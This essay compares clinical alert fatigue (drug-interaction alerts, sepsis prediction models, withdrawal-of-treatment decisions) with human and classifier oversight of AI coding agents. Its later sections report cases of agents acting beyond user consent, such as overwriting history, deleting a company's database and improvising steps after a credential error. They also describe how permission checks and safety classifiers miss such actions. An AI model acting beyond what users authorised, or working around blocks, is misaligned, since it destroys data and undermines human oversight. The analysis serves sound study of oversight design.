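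Showing only the most serious alerts doesn't necessarily help. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers two years at a Belgian hospital, UZ Leuven, where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Nearly half of the alerts were about combining a factor Xa inhibitor (a drug that prevents blood clots) with another anticoagulant, and prescribers overrode 92% of those.

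Many overrides are correct, because the patient may have taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies, in most of which pharmacists or other reviewers checked whether the overrides were appropriate. The table shows the lowest and highest results from individual studies. (The ranges in the review's summary differ somewhat from the results it lists.)

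| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Poor kidney function | 12–88% |
| Drugs that are risky for older people | 14–57% |

Reviewers within the same study usually agreed, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. But inappropriate overrides do seem to cause harm, since all five studies that looked for harm linked them to more adverse drug events.

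Doctors often have to give a reason for an override, and the most common one is "will monitor". O'Sullivan and colleagues found that one can learn little from these reasons about alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many alerts. A doctor who selects "will monitor" may really plan to do so, or may just be choosing the quickest option on the menu.

Alerts are so frequent that staff have little time to read them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 alerts a month interrupted staff and took up about 71 hours of their time, or roughly five seconds per alert. In a survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians called alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by them and 55% admitted dismissing some unread.

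*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. One explanation is fatigue. Another is that patients who set off many alerts are often complicated cases whose doctors have already considered the risks and benefits of their drugs.

Hospitals mostly try to reduce needless alerts by ranking alerts by severity or taking the patient's test results into account. The hospital in the physician survey instead removed two types of alert, which had produced about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts evidently had little effect, but the result doesn't show that doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

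Other approaches include requiring a reason for overriding serious alerts and training software to hide the alerts a prescriber usually dismisses. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, each has proved feasible only in single-site studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues found just five studies that looked at clinical outcomes, so the evidence that hospitals can cut alerts is much stronger than the evidence that patients benefit.

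Alerts about deteriorating patients have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects on staff, 14 positive effects and 4 mixed effects. Some staff ignored the alarms or switched them off.

### Two sepsis alarms

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. One independent validation, which *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites, found that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis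 (a sensitivity of 33%) and that about seven in eight of its alarms were false (a positive predictive value of 12%).

One problem was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could look accurate by reflecting that suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using data from before they ordered a blood culture. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

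Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
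|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, and its AUC hardly fell when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. In the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs.

Even so, about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alarms. Only 2–4% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis, so staff would have to check 24 to 69 alarms to find one that did. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alarms, and modelled a system that stays quiet for eight hours after each one. Hospitals also can't copy one another's settings, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases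 was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia.

Staff responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, than to Epic's model. At clinicians' request, the system at one hospital alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, usually within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated. Working with clinicians may explain much of the difference between the two systems, but they also had different training data, definitions of sepsis and institutional support.

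Physician's Weekly describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points for patients whom the system also marked as high risk. It also notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the system.

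Reviewers sometimes call this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to anything. TREWS flagged every one of the 6,877, and the researchers compared those whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly with the rest. Suppose that quick confirmation makes no difference at all, but that clinicians respond sooner when sepsis is obvious, and that patients with obvious sepsis tend to do better. (The numbers are invented.)

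| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 50 of 500 died (10%) | 10 of 100 died (10%) |
| Unclear sepsis | 50 of 200 died (25%) | 50 of 200 died (25%) |
| All patients | 100 of 700 died (14%) | 60 of 300 died (20%) |

Quick confirmation seems to lower the death rate by almost six percentage points, even though it saved nobody. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, which reduces this kind of error, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a ward so overstretched that everything happens late. The bias could also run the other way if staff hurry to the sickest patients first, in which case the comparison would hide a real benefit.

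The comparison also doesn't show what the alarm itself contributed, because some doctors who confirmed an alert quickly would have treated the patient just as fast without it. To measure that, researchers need patients at hospitals without the alarm. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) did this for a general deterioration alarm by comparing deaths within 30 days at hospitals that had the system and hospitals still waiting for it. Nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients the alarm flagged and reported to each hospital's rapid-response team, so ward staff didn't have to deal with every alert.

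Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found only one randomised trial, at a single centre in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving when the alarm was used, compared with about 60% under usual care. The faster treatment is useful, but it is not evidence that the alarm improved survival.

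*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of many kinds of sepsis alert and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced one. But hospitals often train staff and change their treatment rules when they install an alert, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the alert itself.

### Stopping treatment without the required evidence

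The cardiac arrest guidelines recommend continuing treatment and reassessing the patient when the prognosis is indeterminate. Some doctors withdraw treatment anyway, which is the more dangerous kind of override.

At the Australian hospital that Smith and colleagues studied, the fast NSE blood test raised the share of withdrawals that met the two-sign rule from 36% to 63% (19 of 30). In 7 of the 11 cases that still failed it, NSE was above the cut-off but the records contained no second sign, and often nobody had looked for one. Doctors recorded an EEG in only 11 of the 30 patients and tested the N20 in none. They also took about as long as before to conclude that the prognosis was poor, so the new test seems to have added evidence without changing the rest of the process much.

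The reasons doctors write down can be very vague. Rubenstein, Stafford and colleagues, in *Discrepancies Between Neuroprognostication Assessments and End-of-Life Decision-Making*, reviewed 112 withdrawals on neurological grounds at two academic hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Pupil reflexes were present on day three in 49% of the patients. The notes contained some version of "unlikely to have meaningful improvement" in 55% of cases, cited the N20 in 8%, and cited NSE in only one case. These decisions didn't break the two-sign rule, which came later. But a reason as vague as "unlikely to have meaningful improvement" gives a later reviewer nothing to check, much like "will monitor" after a drug alert.

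Publishing a stricter guideline may not change much by itself. Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*, followed 301 patients at a Portuguese hospital. After the 2021 guideline appeared, the share of patients with an NSE test rose from 1% to 35%, but the use of other tests and the timing of withdrawal did not change significantly. Patients whose care followed the guideline more closely were also more likely to survive, but that may be because patients who died early did not live long enough to have the later tests.

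### When people disagree about continuing

Sometimes a family wants treatment to continue but the doctors think it can't help. The five intensive care societies that narrowed the meaning of "futility" in 2015 also agreed on a procedure for disputes over potentially inappropriate treatment. The hospital first brings in people skilled at resolving such conflicts and explains the procedure to the family. A doctor from outside the team gives a second opinion, and a hospital committee with members from several professions, often an ethics committee, reviews the case. If the committee agrees with the doctors, the family can look for another hospital willing to continue treatment and can appeal to an outside body, such as a court. When there isn't time for the full procedure, the doctors should complete as much of it as they can.

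Texas law sets out a similar procedure. Once the committee sides with the doctors, the hospital must normally continue treatment for 25 days while the family looks for another hospital. Until 2023 the period was 10 days.

A procedure like this gives the family a hearing and protects the patient from one doctor's bias. It is less likely to catch a mistake that all the doctors share. If a sedative has flattened the patient's EEG, a second doctor who reads the same recording may well agree with the first. The committee could catch that error by asking when the sedation stopped.

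In the Netherlands, doctors may legally withdraw treatment they consider futile. Many guidelines recommend that they first hold a multidisciplinary meeting and talk to the family, but who attends these meetings varies, and their decisions may vary too. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make these decisions more consistent. Two Amsterdam hospitals built it with the Delft company Councyl.

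Thoral and colleagues showed 36 intensive care doctors 25 hypothetical patients each. For every patient, the doctor chose to continue treatment, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. The researchers fitted a model that weights 12 details, such as age, frailty and expected disability. The weights add up to the logarithm of the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it.

If the patient or family would most likely find the expected disability unacceptable, rather than possibly acceptable, the weight is −3.28. This divides the odds of continuing by e^3.28, or about 27. Each additional 15 years of age has a weight of −1.85 and divides the odds by about 6, so an 85-year-old's odds are about 1/250 of those of an otherwise identical 40-year-old. The expected length of stay in intensive care made almost no difference, although doctors had suggested including it.

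A doctor enters a real patient's details and sees what share of colleagues would make each choice. In one example, only 9% would continue. Colours show which details count for or against continuing. This could help a doctor who disagrees with the team find out why, or show that the disagreement is about age rather than the patient's organs.

But the 9% is a model's estimate from answers about imaginary patients with no named disease. None of the 36 doctors has seen the patient in question. The figure also measures opinion, not the chance of recovery, so if doctors are too pessimistic about a certain kind of patient, the system will present their shared mistake as a consensus. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reinforce the majority view, which is partly why it shows percentages and gives no advice. They haven't yet tested its effect on real decisions, and four of them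 own, co-founded or work for Councyl.

### What an override record can teach a model

Hospitals log every override, but *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against automatically labeling an alert as wrong because a doctor dismissed it. The alert may have been a duplicate, come at an awkward moment, or missed an exception that the doctor knew about.

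Some alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one about suicide risk that relied on old diagnoses, such as depression, instead of the reason the patient had come to hospital. Another prompted doctors to check a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist had finished the first part of that check. Nearly everyone should override such alerts, so a high override rate is a good way to find them.

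The same rate can also hide a useful alert. If UZ Leuven trained a model to suppress whatever its prescribers usually override, it would probably suppress the alert about two anticoagulants first. Some of those overrides may have been for patients switching from one drug to the other, and some for patients at real risk of bleeding, but both look the same in the log.

The patient's outcome doesn't establish whether an alert was needed either. A doctor may override an alert but check the patient's blood every day because of it. If the checks prevent a bleed, the alert looks needless, just as successful treatment made the blood pressure warnings look false. A clinician's confirmation of a sepsis alarm isn't independent evidence that the alarm was right, because the alarm may have led the clinician to suspect sepsis.

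An override record reliably shows what people do. A model trained on it can predict which alerts they will probably dismiss and how quickly, which helps a hospital decide what to redesign. To learn which dismissals were mistakes, the hospital needs reviewers to judge a random sample of alerts, including some that doctors accepted. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review show that reviewers can do this consistently, though they judged whether a decision was reasonable, not what would have happened if the doctor had decided differently.

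### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

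They may well do, but the approval rate can't establish it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and never makes a mistake | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves 95% by habit and judges the rest perfectly | 5 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Refuses 5% at random without reading | 5 | 495 | 95% |

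A reviewer who works by habit stops 5 harmful requests and lets 95 through. But the perfect reviewer also approves nearly every request, because nearly all requests are harmless. A manager who judged the three reviewers by approval rate alone would conclude that the one who refuses at random was the most careful.

Showing people a request known to be dangerous tests whether they will refuse it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

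The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. These conditions less easily explain the decline over a session. It resembles the fall in doctors' acceptance of drug alerts as the alerts pile up, except that doctors who tire dismiss the warning, while programmers approve the action.

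Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its automatic mode, a model that checks actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Adding an inattentive person to a good classifier therefore helps very little, and here it would have raised the total from 89% to just under 90%.

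The classifier does less well on real cases. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. When it missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. On ordinary work at Anthropic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

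At those rates, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 harmful requests in the example and about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Two in three of those 123 requests would be harmful, instead of one in a hundred, so a person who saw only them would have good reason to read them. But the other 17 harmful actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and still stop about 40 harmless ones.

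When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task before involving the user. The user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor's coding agent uses a similar arrangement. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats that use it have at least one interruption.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one for TREWS. The experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

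### How supervision changes with experience

Few of an agent's actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface. It judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and found signs of some human involvement in 73%. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings class about a fifth of agents' *tools* as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because agents mostly read and edit files.

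A small risk per action adds up over a long task. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a run of 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time. Real irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many runs will have none and some will have several. Claude judged each action in isolation and couldn't see whether, for example, a customer's system kept a backup or had a person checking the results later.

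New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between user messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

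That is plausible, though people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Not all interruptions were about safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Watching an agent works well when it is heading the wrong way and its steps can be undone. It would hardly have helped PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds. Irreversible actions need a check before they run, and experienced users often remove those checks. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off,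 much as some nurses had switched off their monitors' alarms.

Users do pay attention to some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time. Many may prefer a different approach, but they must at least have read the plan. If the plan listed irreversible steps, attentive users would see them. The list wouldn't include steps the agent improvises later, as the PocketOS agent apparently did when it ran into the credential error.

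### Hospital practices and their counterparts

| Hospital practice | Counterpart for agents | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removing low-value alerts | Letting safe commands run without asking | Fewer interruptions in both settings; little on outcomes |
| Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours | A "don't ask again" button | A simulation of alarm numbers in hospitals |
| Nurses who screen alerts first | A classifier that checks actions first | For agents, a controlled test by the company that makes the classifier |
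| Requiring a reason for an override | Requiring explicit approval of a named consequence | Single-site studies in hospitals |
| Second opinion and committee review | Approval by a second person | Little for either |

An eight-hour silence on a sepsis alert covers one patient and ends by itself. By contrast, a user who clicks "don't ask again" for shell commands may be thinking of a harmless test, but the same permission can cover a deletion next month. A safer permission would expire and cover only the command the user had seen.

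Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a check similar to a required reason. Before a step with serious consequences, the agent would pause, state what the step will do and ask the user to approve exactly that. It would also record what was missing and how the problem was resolved, and a later reviewer would learn far more from that record than from a reason like "will monitor". Their tests measured how many hazardous actions the check blocked. We don't know whether people would still read such a message the fiftieth time, and the experience with drug alerts suggests using it sparingly.

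Programmers routinely check each other's changes, and a second person could also review an agent's irreversible actions. This should work best if the second person has different information, such as the list of backups, rather than just the same request with a colleague's approval already on it. A committee would be much too slow for most of an agent's work, but a company might reasonably want one before letting an agent destroy the only copy of something.

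Software companies can also test their reviewers by occasionally inserting a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved, as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. Such tests would be hard to run on a hospital ward, where a fake alarm might draw a nurse away from a real patient. If a company's reviewers stopped only one planted request in twenty, it would know that their approval was weak evidence that a request was safe.
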